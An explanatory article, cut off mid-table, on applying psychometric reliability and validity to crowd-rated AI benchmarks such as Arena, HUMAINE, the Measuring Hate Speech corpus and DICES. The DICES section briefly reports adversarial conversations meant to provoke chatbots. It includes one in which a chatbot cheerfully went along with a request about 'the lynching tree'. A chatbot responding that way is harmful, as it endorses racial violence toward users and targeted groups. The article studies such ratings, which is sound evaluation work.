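# Applying psychometrics to crowd-rated AI benchmarks, and where it stops working

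## What crowd-rated benchmarks measure and what they borrow from psychology

A crowd-rated benchmark is a test of AI systems whose scores are based on many people's judgements. Developers use such tests for properties that a program cannot check against a fact, such as whether a reply is helpful, whether a comment is insulting, or which of two poems reads better. Showing that the total of these judgements measures something is harder than adding them up, and psychologists have worked on that problem since at least 1904, when Charles Spearman showed how to correct a correlation for errors in the measurements behind it. Their field, psychometrics, is the study of how to turn test answers and ratings into measurements.

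AI researchers now borrow openly from psychometrics. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2026), treats evaluation as inference, in which the evaluator uses observed responses to estimate a property that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists call such a property a construct. Intelligence and anxiety are constructs, and so is a chatbot's helpfulness. Truong and Koyejo complain that new benchmarks arrive faster than anyone can study how well they measure, and they still refer readers to Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 book on mental test scores.

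### Three forms

Some benchmarks use crowd labels as an answer key. Suppose researchers show each of 1,000 online comments to five raters and ask whether it is insulting. If at least three say yes, the key lists the comment as insulting. An AI system then classifies the same comments, and its score is the percentage on which it matches the key. The raters never see the system's output, but their mistakes still affect its score. If the majority misjudged 50 of the comments, a system that classified every comment correctly would score 95%, while a system that made the same 50 mistakes and no others would score 100%.

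Other benchmarks collect absolute ratings. A rater reads a prompt and one reply, then grades the reply against their own standard, for instance from 1 (useless) to 5 (very helpful). A system's score is the average grade of its replies, so it depends on both the replies and where the raters draw the line between a 3 and a 4.

In the remaining form, raters vote between two replies. For example, someone asks for a packing list for a week in Norway, reads lists from two systems and picks one. The vote shows which list the rater preferred, but not whether either list was good. A system's share of wins also depends on its opponents, so the organisers need a statistical model to turn votes into scores. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one score and calculates the odds that one system beats another from the difference between their scores.

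### Arena in 2026

The best-known vote benchmark is Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous systems reply, and the visitor votes. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) explains that the site reveals the names only after the vote, then draws new systems for the next reply. Visitors can also pick two named systems to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes do not count towards the ranking. Excluding them keeps systems from rising in the ranking because of a well-known name.

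On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 systems on its text chat leaderboard. Each vote compares two systems, so the average system took part in about 43,000 votes. The whole platform, which also ranks systems for images, video and web design, is much larger. In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. By those figures, at most about one conversation in eight led to a vote, partly because some parts of the site have no voting.

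AI companies use Arena's ranking and are also its customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major lab uses Arena, and that it sells labs and other businesses detailed analyses based on its users' judgements. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Developers also put unreleased models on the site, which Arena's *How It Works* presents as a way for the public to influence their development.

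Arena no longer relies only on votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that it added an Alignment Index on 8 October 2026. The index uses sessions where AI agents carry out real tasks to look for failures such as unauthorised actions. The text board is still based on preference votes. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report of the standings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability.

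### Objects, raters and scores

All three forms have an object to measure, one or more questions about it, raters who answer the questions, and a rule that turns their answers into a score. On Arena's text board, the objects are AI systems, the question is which reply the visitor prefers, the raters are the visitors, and the rule is the Bradley–Terry model. "System" here means the underlying AI model together with its version, settings and surrounding software, which is why the top entry in November was listed as "Gemini 4 Carbon (High)", where "High" is the setting.

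The rest of this discussion uses an example in which four chatbots, A, B, C and D, answer the same prompts. In one prompt, a user has missed two loan payments and wants to know what to do. In another, someone asks for the third time how to attach a file to an email. A crowd rates how respectfully each reply treats the user, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Each prompt with its reply is an item. The construct is respectful treatment of the user, and a chatbot's score is the average of all its ratings.

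The crowd rates individual replies, and the benchmark uses those ratings to score the chatbot. The claim that chatbot B is more respectful than chatbot C is therefore an inference from a limited set of replies to certain prompts, rated by certain people.

### True score, error and reliability

Suppose chatbot B scores 3.8. With another crowd it might have scored 3.5. Classical test theory, the oldest body of psychometric theory, deals with this by splitting every score in two:

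observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that an object would get over endless independent repetitions of the same measurement, a thought experiment that sits more easily with some objects than with others. If B's true score is 3.6, the error was +0.2 with one crowd and −0.1 with the other. Nobody ever sees a true score. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and have no connection with the true scores, and under those assumptions the spread of the observed scores is the sum of two spreads. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

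variance of observed scores = variance of true scores + variance of errors

Reliability is the share of the total that comes from real differences:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Suppose the four chatbots have true scores of 3.2, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4. The mean is 3.8, the squared distances from it are 0.36, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36, and the variance is 0.20. If the errors have a variance of 0.05, reliability is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80. This means that four fifths of the variance in the observed scores comes from real differences between the chatbots.

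Suppose the same crowd rates four chatbots with much closer true scores of 3.65, 3.75, 3.85 and 3.95. The raters are as careful as before, so the error variance is still 0.05, but the variance of the true scores falls to 0.0125 and reliability drops to 0.0125 ÷ 0.0625 = 0.20. Reliability is therefore a property of a set of scores for a particular group of objects, not a fixed quality of the questionnaire or the crowd.

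A ranking can be highly reliable overall and still order its top systems almost at random. Arena's text board covers 427 systems, and its votes easily separate the strong ones from the weak ones, but most readers care about the top, where the systems are nearly equal. In the week to 22 November, IT之家 found only two points between the systems in seventh and tenth place, and it treated gaps within the margin of error as ties.

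Because true scores cannot be observed directly, researchers estimate reliability by having two separate crowds rate the same chatbots and correlating the two sets of scores. If both sets reflect the same true scores and have independent errors of equal variance, their correlation equals the reliability, apart from chance variation. That variation would be large with only four chatbots, so a real study would need more.

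### Validity

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the intended construct. High reliability does not provide that evidence, because scores can be consistently wrong, like the readings from a kitchen scale that always adds 500 grams.

The error is usually harder to see in a crowd-rated benchmark. In an example with invented figures, two separate crowds rate the four chatbots for respect. Researchers then count courtesy phrases such as "great question" in the replies and ask 100 users of each chatbot whether it talked down to them.

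| Chatbot | Score from one crowd | Score from another crowd | Courtesy phrases per reply | Users in 100 who felt talked down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 31 |
| B | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 18 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 22 |
| D | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 9 |

The two crowds' scores have a correlation of 0.99, which by the usual method of estimation makes them about as reliable as scores can be. But chatbot A, which scored highest, left the most users feeling talked down to, and the lowest-scoring chatbot left the fewest. Both crowds seem to have rewarded polite phrases. It would be wrong to report that A is the most respectful chatbot, and hiring a third crowd would only make that conclusion look better supported.

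The word "true" in "true score" is misleading here. A's true score is about 4.45 because repeated crowds would give it roughly that rating. It includes the bonus for courtesy phrases, which recurs in each repetition, while the error term includes only what changes between repetitions. Truong and Koyejo describe a real bias of this kind in benchmarks where a language model does the rating. Some of these model raters favour a reply because of its position, such as being shown first. They note that such a bias can be reliable, and that a reliability analysis can still miss it. If the organisers always show A's reply first, A gains the same undeserved advantage every time, but if they shuffle the order, much of the bias becomes ordinary error, which a reliability analysis can detect.

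Low reliability also limits validity. The correlation between observed and true scores is the square root of the reliability, which for the four closely matched chatbots above is √0.20, or about 0.45. As long as the errors are random, their scores cannot be expected to correlate more strongly than that with anything else, including real respect for users. Higher reliability would raise this limit but would not guarantee that the scores are valid.

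Validity has no formula like the one for reliability. Truong and Koyejo explain that quite different structures behind the scores can produce the same observed responses, so evidence for validity has to accumulate. They sort this evidence into five kinds: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. For the respect benchmark, a researcher might check whether the prompts cover the situations in which chatbots tend to be rude (content), or whether the scores track an outside measure such as the users' own reports (criterion). The table fails the criterion check but might pass the content check.

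Arena's text board shows how wide the gap between score and construct can be. The heading is "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", but voters choose which of two replies they prefer. Inferring the best system from the preferred replies may well be sound for many purposes, but it needs separate evidence, which more votes cannot provide. Arena tells visitors that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes do make it more reliable, but whether they make it more representative depends on who casts them. Another million votes from the same sort of visitor would make the estimate of those visitors' taste more precise without improving the estimate of anyone else's.

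### Judging people and judging machines

Most psychological tests measure the person who answers the questions. A vocabulary test, for example, scores the pupil who takes it. When people judge an AI model's replies in a crowd-rated benchmark, their judgements become the model's score. The closest parallel in education is essay marking, where an examiner's judgements also determine someone else's grade, although the one being graded is human.

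Crowd-rated benchmarks therefore rely on two sets of assumptions, and one can hold while the other fails. The assumptions about raters include that they understand the question in the same way, judge independently, and stay about equally strict through the day. A person grading a chatbot's reply gets tired, misreads instructions and avoids the ends of the scale much as a person marking an essay does, so what psychologists have learned about raters should carry over with little change, except where the raters are themselves models.

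The assumptions about the object being measured come from a century of measuring people. Psychologists assume that the object has a fairly stable level of the property, that one measurement does not alter the next, and that a score means the same thing for every object. They had to argue for these assumptions even with people, who remember questions and improve with practice, and the assumptions need new arguments when the object is an AI system. The borrowed vocabulary makes this easy to miss. For example, when Truong and Koyejo divide the variation in benchmark results into its sources, they keep the traditional label "person" for the part that reflects real differences between AI systems.

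AI systems differ from people in ways that affect psychometric formulas. A developer can replace a system overnight under the same name, or run thousands of copies of it at once. The developer can also use the ratings to choose which version to release. Companies test several variants on Arena under codenames before a release, and Arena tells users that their feedback can influence "which models move forward."

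## Defining the property to be rated and whose judgement counts

Both crowds in the respect example rewarded polite phrases, partly because of the question they were asked. If a designer only asks raters how respectfully a reply treats the user, each rater has to decide what respect means, and "great question" is easy to spot. The designer can reduce this problem by defining the property before collecting ratings, describing what low, middle and high levels of it look like, and writing questions that distinguish those levels. The designer must also decide whose judgement the score should reflect, because two groups can read the same definition and rate the same reply differently.

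### The Measuring Hate Speech instrument

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is a well-documented example of how to define a property. It contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, which 11,143 people rated in 2019. Earlier datasets mostly sorted comments into two or three classes, such as hate speech and not hate speech. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) treated hatefulness as a continuous scale, like temperature, and described eight levels of it.

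| Level | What the comment does |
|---|---|
| 5. Genocide | Supports killing all or many members of a group |
| 4. Violence | Threatens or supports hurting members of a group |
| 3. Dehumanisation | Compares a group to animals, insects or a disease |
| 2. Hostility | Attacks a group with slurs, profanity or insults |
| 1. Bias | Shows prejudice against a group |
| 0. Neutral | Mentions a group without harm |
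| −1. Counterspeech | Answers hate speech and tries to undermine it |
| −2. Supportive | Expresses respect, pride or solidarity |

A group here means people who share a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or disability. The researchers took these characteristics from US hate-crime law. They ranked dehumanisation just below violence because speech that denies a group's humanity can lead to attacks on it.

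The team developed the definitions and examples together. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* (2020), they read thousands of comments and chose ten examples for each level. When a comment seemed to fit two levels, they reworded the definitions.

They then wrote ten questions. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) gives the full wording. Several questions present a statement, for instance that the comment calls for violence against the group, and ask how strongly the rater agrees. The last column below gives each question's position on the finished scale, which the researchers estimated with a statistical model called a Rasch model. The higher the number, the more hateful a comment has to be before raters tend to choose the more hateful answers.

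| Question | What the rater judges | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How negative the comment is | −2.62 |
| Respect | How disrespectful it is towards the group | −2.26 |
| Attack or defend | Whether it attacks the group or defends it | −1.10 |
| Insult | Whether it insults the group | −0.94 |
| Status | Whether it calls the group inferior | −0.51 |
| Dehumanise | Whether it dehumanises the group | 0.61 |
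| Humiliate | Whether it humiliates the group | 0.63 |
| Hate speech | Whether it fits a given definition of hate speech | 0.86 |
| Violence | Whether it calls for violence against the group | 2.22 |
| Genocide | Whether it calls for killing a large part of the group | 3.11 |

The spread of positions matters because a single question can miss differences between comments. Raters would answer no to the violence question for most comments, whether friendly or insulting, and on the sentiment question they would mark both an insult and a death threat as strongly negative.

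A definition of this kind is a hypothesis, and the ratings also gave evidence against parts of it. Example comments for hostility and dehumanisation had similar average scores, as did those for violence and genocide, and Kennedy and colleagues suggested merging each pair. They had originally placed counterspeech at the far end of the scale, beyond supportive comments. But their counterspeech example scored −0.82 and their supportive one −2.99, and the later version of the paper swaps the two levels. Raters also had trouble using all five answers consistently on the severe questions, so the team reduced the genocide question to two answers for scoring.

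The definition also determined which comments the team needed. Hate speech makes up less than 1% of online comments, so a random sample would have left the upper levels almost empty. The researchers used prediction models to find comments likely to be hateful or supportive, and sampled those more heavily. Each rater received 26 comments from across the range, six of them from the set of examples. Because of the uneven sampling, the plain average score in the corpus does not describe the average comment on Twitter or Reddit.

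An instrument that works with people may need adjusting for other raters. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) gave the ten questions to nine language models. The models ordered the comments much as people had, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but applied a higher threshold on the most severe questions.

### Four questions about respect

The same method works for the chatbots. Suppose the designer defines a respectful reply as one that takes the user's problem seriously and treats the user as able to deal with it. The definition should also state which qualities don't count as respect, in this case accuracy, length and courtesy phrases such as "great question". The designer then describes each level of respect for a typical prompt, such as the one from the user who has missed two loan payments.

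| Level | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Low | Scolds the user for poor budgeting |
| Middle | Stays civil but gives general tips on saving money, as if no payment were overdue |
| High | Addresses the missed payments, explains the options and leaves the choice to the user |

Four questions can separate these levels:

1. Does the reply mock, insult or scold the user?
2. Does the reply talk down to the user, for example by lecturing?
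3. Does the reply take account of what the user said about their situation?
4. Does the reply explain the options and leave the decision to the user?

A reply earns a point for each "no" to the first two questions and each "yes" to the last two. The fourth question suits the loan prompt but hardly applies when someone wants to attach a file to an email, because there is little to decide. The designer therefore needs enough prompts that involve a choice, or no replies will reach the top of the scale.

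A small trial can test whether the questions form one scale. Suppose that of 200 replies to prompts like the loan one, 190 earn the point on the first question, 150 on the second, 110 on the third and 40 on the fourth. The questions then run from easy to hard as planned. If they measure a single property, almost all of the 40 replies that earn the hardest point should also earn the easier ones. But if 25 of those 40 lose the second point because they lecture the user before leaving the decision to them, a score of three could describe either a condescending reply that offers a choice or a considerate one that does not. The designer should then report these questions separately or rethink the definition.

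### Evidence that the questions measure the property

A careful definition does not guarantee that the scores measure what it defines. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described this problem in psychology in their 1955 paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Employers can compare a typing test with how fast people type at work, but psychologists have no such standard to compare an anxiety test with. Cronbach and Meehl proposed stating how a construct such as anxiety should relate to other things, then checking those predictions one by one. They called the predicted relationships a nomological network.

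Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought the idea to debates about fair algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), arguing that many harms in that field come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* adopts a stricter definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. In the chapter's example, a coding benchmark with items from a popular tutorial site is invalid under this definition because its scores reflect which models had memorised the site.

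The designer of the respect benchmark should first collect evidence of coverage. Experts in customer service or counselling could list situations beyond the debt and email prompts, such as a user writing poor English or rejecting the chatbot's advice, and check that the benchmark includes them.

Next, the scores should correlate with other measures of respect and correlate only weakly with things that are not respect, such as reply length or the use of bullet points. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant evidence, and a designer needs both. Suppose that across 300 replies, the crowd's scores have a correlation of 0.60 with grades from trained communication coaches. That looks encouraging until the designer finds that both sets of scores have a correlation of 0.70 with reply length. The partial correlation estimates how closely the crowd and the coaches agree once length is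 held constant:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between crowd and coaches, and r₁₃ and r₂₃ are their correlations with length. The result is (0.60 − 0.49) ÷ 0.51, or about 0.22. Much of the apparent agreement about respect could come from a shared preference for long replies.

This calculation cannot settle whether length is a distraction, because taking a debt problem seriously may need more words. The designer could learn more by padding half the replies with sentences that add nothing and asking new raters to score both versions. If the padded replies score higher, the raters are rewarding length itself.

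*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a problem that can arise without discriminant checks. When researchers use standard psychological methods to extract abilities from language models' test results, the main "ability" is often a stand-in for model size.

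Finally, the scores should predict an outcome outside the benchmark, such as how many of each chatbot's users complain next month that it talked down to them. This evidence is persuasive because it comes from other people at another time, but only if the outcome can be trusted. Complaints are an imperfect measure because they also depend on whether the chatbot solved the user's problem. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that this approach is circular, since a perfect outside measure of the construct would make the benchmark unnecessary.

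Developers often publish benchmarks without such evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined the property they tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks of similar properties. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare systems.

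The figure of 53.4% is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. All the percentages are also approximate. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Only 13.0% of the benchmarks used human ratings, so the review describes the whole field more than it describes crowd-rated tests. Bean and colleagues do give advice that applies to crowd-rated tests, recommending that designers describe their raters' demographics and report how much subjective labels vary.

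### Choosing the raters

The claim "Chatbot B is more respectful than chatbot C" is incomplete until the designer says whose judgement it refers to, such as that of adults in Britain, the customers of one bank, or people in debt. That population is part of the property's definition, and the raters have to represent it.

The cheapest option is a convenience sample, which consists of whoever is easy to reach. Arena's voters are one, because they choose to visit the site and vote anonymously. The hate speech raters were workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Sachdeva and colleagues report that over 80% identified as White and that nearly half had some graduate education. Adding more raters from the same source would not make either sample more representative.

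Quotas set the number of raters from each group in advance. If the aim is to describe a population, the quotas should match its make-up. If the aim is to compare groups, equal quotas work better because they give small groups enough raters for a reliable estimate. However, the unweighted average across equal groups doesn't describe any real population.

Reweighting corrects this after the ratings are collected. Suppose 100 people rate chatbots B and C. Of these raters, 80% are under 35, compared with 30% of the target population. The younger raters give B an average of 4.2 and the older ones give it 3.4. Both groups give C 3.8.

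| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 100 raters | 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3.4 = 4.04 | 3.80 |
| Average weighted to the population | 0.3 × 4.2 + 0.7 × 3.4 = 3.64 | 3.80 |

B wins in the sample, but C wins in the population. To get the second row, the designer gives each younger rater a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375 and each older rater a weight of 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5. The result is less precise because 20 people now carry 70% of the total weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 10,000 ÷ 256.25, so the 100 raters give about as much precision as 39 raters would in a sample that needed no weighting.

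Reweighting also assumes that the older raters in the sample judge as other older people do. People over 55 who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, and weighting by age won't correct that. Reweighting also can't represent a group that has no raters in the sample.

### HUMAINE

HUMAINE is a vote benchmark that combines quotas with reweighting. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 AI models, sampling from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns. The participant then named a winner or a tie on four aspects of the conversation and overall.

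The researchers' statistical model gives each AI model a baseline score for each kind of judgement, then adjusts it for a participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. For the final ranking, the researchers average those adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the US and British census populations.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. Newer versions have since replaced it, so the differences between groups are now more interesting than the winner. Age mattered most: a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth.

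Ranks also shift by chance, particularly in the lower part of the table, where many models were statistically indistinguishable. But the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, between 1,848 and 2,636 each, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why age stands out. Older participants may also have asked about different topics, in which case part of the age gap would reflect the models' strengths on those topics rather than a difference in taste.

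The choice of question also changed the ranking. xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for performing the task and eighth for communication style. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, against 10% for the choice of overall winner. Participants mostly asked for information, which rarely gives a model the chance to do anything unsafe. A clear question is of little use when the items don't bring out the property, and Petrova and colleagues call for more specialised scenarios to test safety.

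All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that carefully recruited raters matter. They have published the data, so others can check the result. Their quotas leave out gender and education, and their reweighted results don't cover people outside the two countries.

### Rater background in the DICES safety ratings

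Researchers at Google and two British universities built the DICES dataset to study how people differ in judging whether a chatbot is safe (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful reply. In the part of the dataset with the most balanced raters, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, while most projects collect three to five.

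The quotas were meant to give equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. The final raters were fairly balanced by ethnicity, with 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. They were less balanced by age, with 49 from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people.

Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made the rater's judgement unsafe. About 60% of the judgements were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The crowd's majority label differed from an expert's label on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases the expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe.

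*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would wait. Sixty-one of the 104 raters called this unsafe, including 70% of the Black raters but only 36% of the White ones. If all the raters had been White, a majority would probably not have called it unsafe. However, the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and each percentage comes from about two dozen people, so it provides little evidence of how often such gaps occur.

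Their analysis of the whole dataset, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, found a more complicated pattern. Ethnicity had strong effects in combination with gender, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. More harmful conversations drew more unsafe ratings from every ethnic group, and this effect was strongest among Indigenous and South Asian raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the finding for that group is fragile.

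*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics predicted the DICES ratings only weakly. Agreement on those ratings was also low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings of politeness, which is closer to respect, showed higher agreement (0.44) but also strong effects of race. Groups within a crowd can therefore rate differently even when overall agreement is higher.

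Even modest differences between groups can change labels when the crowd is small. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) took safety ratings of AI-generated images and repeatedly drew five from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. The South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 cases of bias that the other raters marked safe.

### One right label or several

Researchers disagree about what to do with such differences. The older approach assumes that every item has one correct label and that disagreement is error. If five raters each have an independent 80% chance of labelling a comment correctly, the majority will be right 94% of the time, and adding more raters will make it more accurate. On this view, voting is an easy way to find the correct label, and low agreement is a sign that the raters or the instructions need improving.

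The other approach, known as data perspectivism, treats disagreement as information. Its supporters argue that many differences between raters come from their knowledge and experience, and that a dataset should keep every rater's answer. Suppose 30% of a population finds a comment insulting. A majority of five randomly chosen people will call it insulting only 16% of the time, and a majority of 101 people will practically never do so. Majority voting, which is useful for removing errors, would in this case remove the view of almost a third of the population.

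The politeness ratings and the lynching example suggest that disagreement is connected with who the raters are, which it would not be if it were only error. But some raters are careless, and a dataset that keeps every answer also keeps their mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues, who built DICES to capture different views, acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences from mistakes and poor task design.

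Filtering out bad raters does not solve this, because unusual views can look like bad work. Homan and colleagues used unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one of their warning signs. They inspected the flagged raters' answers by hand before removing anyone, but an automatic filter would have removed honest dissenters along with careless raters. Asking people to rate some items again after a few weeks would help, since a careless rater will often change their answer and a rater with a different view will usually repeat it. Someone who has misunderstood the question will also repeat their answer, so the designer should ask for reasons too.

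Kennedy and colleagues take a middle position. They expect raters to differ in how readily they see hatefulness, so they estimate that tendency for each rater and adjust the comment's score for it. This corrects for raters who are stricter or more lenient overall, but not for those who are stricter only about certain targets. Sachdeva and colleagues report such a pattern in the hate speech data, where raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about groups they belonged to.

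The single-label view suits questions whose answers a rater can check. A rater's outlook does not affect whether a comment mentions a religion or whether a reply refers to the user's missed payments. In the hate speech corpus, agreement on which kind of group a comment targeted was above 0.60 for every category except age, while agreement on the original ten questions was below 0.5. Some disagreement about targets remained, partly because raters can miss coded language. When a question has a checkable answer, a designer can settle disputes with better instructions or an informed second opinion.

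A single label also makes sense when the question is whether a reply breaks a written rule. Whoever wrote the rule decides what counts as breaking it, and trained raters should apply it. The 34% gap between experts and crowd in DICES therefore means the crowd made many mistakes if the construct is compliance with a company's safety policy. The expert's label is just one more opinion, however, if the construct is whether the public finds a reply safe.

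Questions about insult, respect or preference suit the other view, because the reaction of the people concerned is part of what the designer wants to measure. A useful result for the second respect question would be that 15% of younger raters and 40% of older ones thought the reply talked down to the user. A majority vote would give "no" in both groups and hide that difference.

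## Choosing between rating scales and comparisons

Raters can rate each reply on its own, or see several replies and choose between them. This choice affects how consistently they answer, how much of their time the benchmark needs, and which claims the scores can support.

### Response formats

In 1932 the psychologist Rensis Likert measured attitudes by asking people how much they agreed with a series of statements. Researchers now use "Likert scale" for almost any set of ordered, labelled categories, including the respect benchmark's scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Raters can grade a reply with a single judgement, so these scales take little work. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales.

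A slider replaces the categories with a line, usually from 0 to 100, so a rater who thinks a reply falls between a 3 and a 4 doesn't have to round. The gain can be small. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers how positive or negative 100 product reviews were, and collected ten ratings per review on a slider and ten on a seven-category scale. The two formats were equally reliable, and both had a correlation of 0.88 with the reviews' true labels.

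In a paired comparison, the rater sees two replies and picks one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone set out the theory in 1927. Unlike with a rating scale, raters don't have to agree on what a 4 means or remember how they used it an hour ago. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 for n items, so 4 items make 6 pairs and 50 items make 1,225. Organisers usually collect votes on only some of the pairs and use a statistical model to turn the votes into scores.

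Best-worst choice collects more information per screen. The rater sees four replies and picks the most and the least respectful. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C beat D. These two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. The usual score is the percentage of times raters chose an item as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst. A reply that appears in eight sets, and that raters choose as best four times and as worst once, scores 50% − 12.5% = 37.5%.

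*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compares the two methods on 3,207 English words and phrases. Crowd workers judged how positive each term was, either on a nine-point scale or by best-worst choice, with the same total number of judgements for each method. The researchers split each set of judgements in half and correlated the two resulting rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choice and 0.95 for the rating scale. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst choice and 0.17 for the rating scale. When workers rated the same term twice on the nine-point scale, they gave a different answer 37% of the time.

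Best-worst choice matched the rating scale's best reliability with 30% as many judgements, but each judgement covered four terms. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that best-worst choice takes about 4.5 times as long as picking a category. At that rate, 30% of the judgements would take 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.35 times as long, so there would be no saving. The ratio may have been lower in this experiment because four single words are quick to read, but four long chatbot replies take longer. Best-worst choice also doesn't guarantee consistency. *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), a benchmark of how closely sentences are related in meaning in African and Asian languages, used it and obtained reliabilities between 0.64 and 0.96 across its datasets.

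A fair test of ratings against comparisons needs the same people to judge the same items both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, using 150 Chinese paintings and 15 experts, five for each type of painting. On a scale where 1 means that all experts produced the same ranking, agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert made 612 comparisons for every 50 ratings, which favoured comparisons, but the researchers report that agreement was still higher for comparisons when they equalised the number of judgements.

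Raters don't always agree closely when they compare chatbots. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how well language models adapt to a user's state, two people agreed almost perfectly on whether replies were correct (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but only moderately on which of two replies was better (0.55). Raters can check whether a reply is correct, but which reply they prefer depends partly on taste. Switching to comparisons cannot remove real differences of opinion.

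Seeing replies side by side can also change what people judge. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes raters who graded replies from 1 to 7, sometimes singly and sometimes in pairs. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the two sets of grades put the replies in a different order. The paper attributes this to people attending to different qualities when they can see another reply. A comparison is therefore not just a more precise rating. A designer should choose the format that resembles how people will use the system, and most chatbot users see one reply.

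### Why averaging ratings can mislead

Another difficulty with ratings is that the numbers may not support arithmetic. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. A reply rated 4 is more respectful than one rated 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that a researcher could relabel five such categories as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. Relabeling them this way would change the average rating.

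Suppose 100 people rate how respectful chatbots B and C are. They consider a reply that shows no respect far worse than one that shows a little, and the remaining gaps between categories are smaller. The second column places each category on a scale of respect from 0 to 100 that nobody can observe directly.

| Category | Actual position | Ratings for B | Ratings for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Not at all | 0 | 20 | 0 |
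| 2. Slightly | 50 | 0 | 0 |
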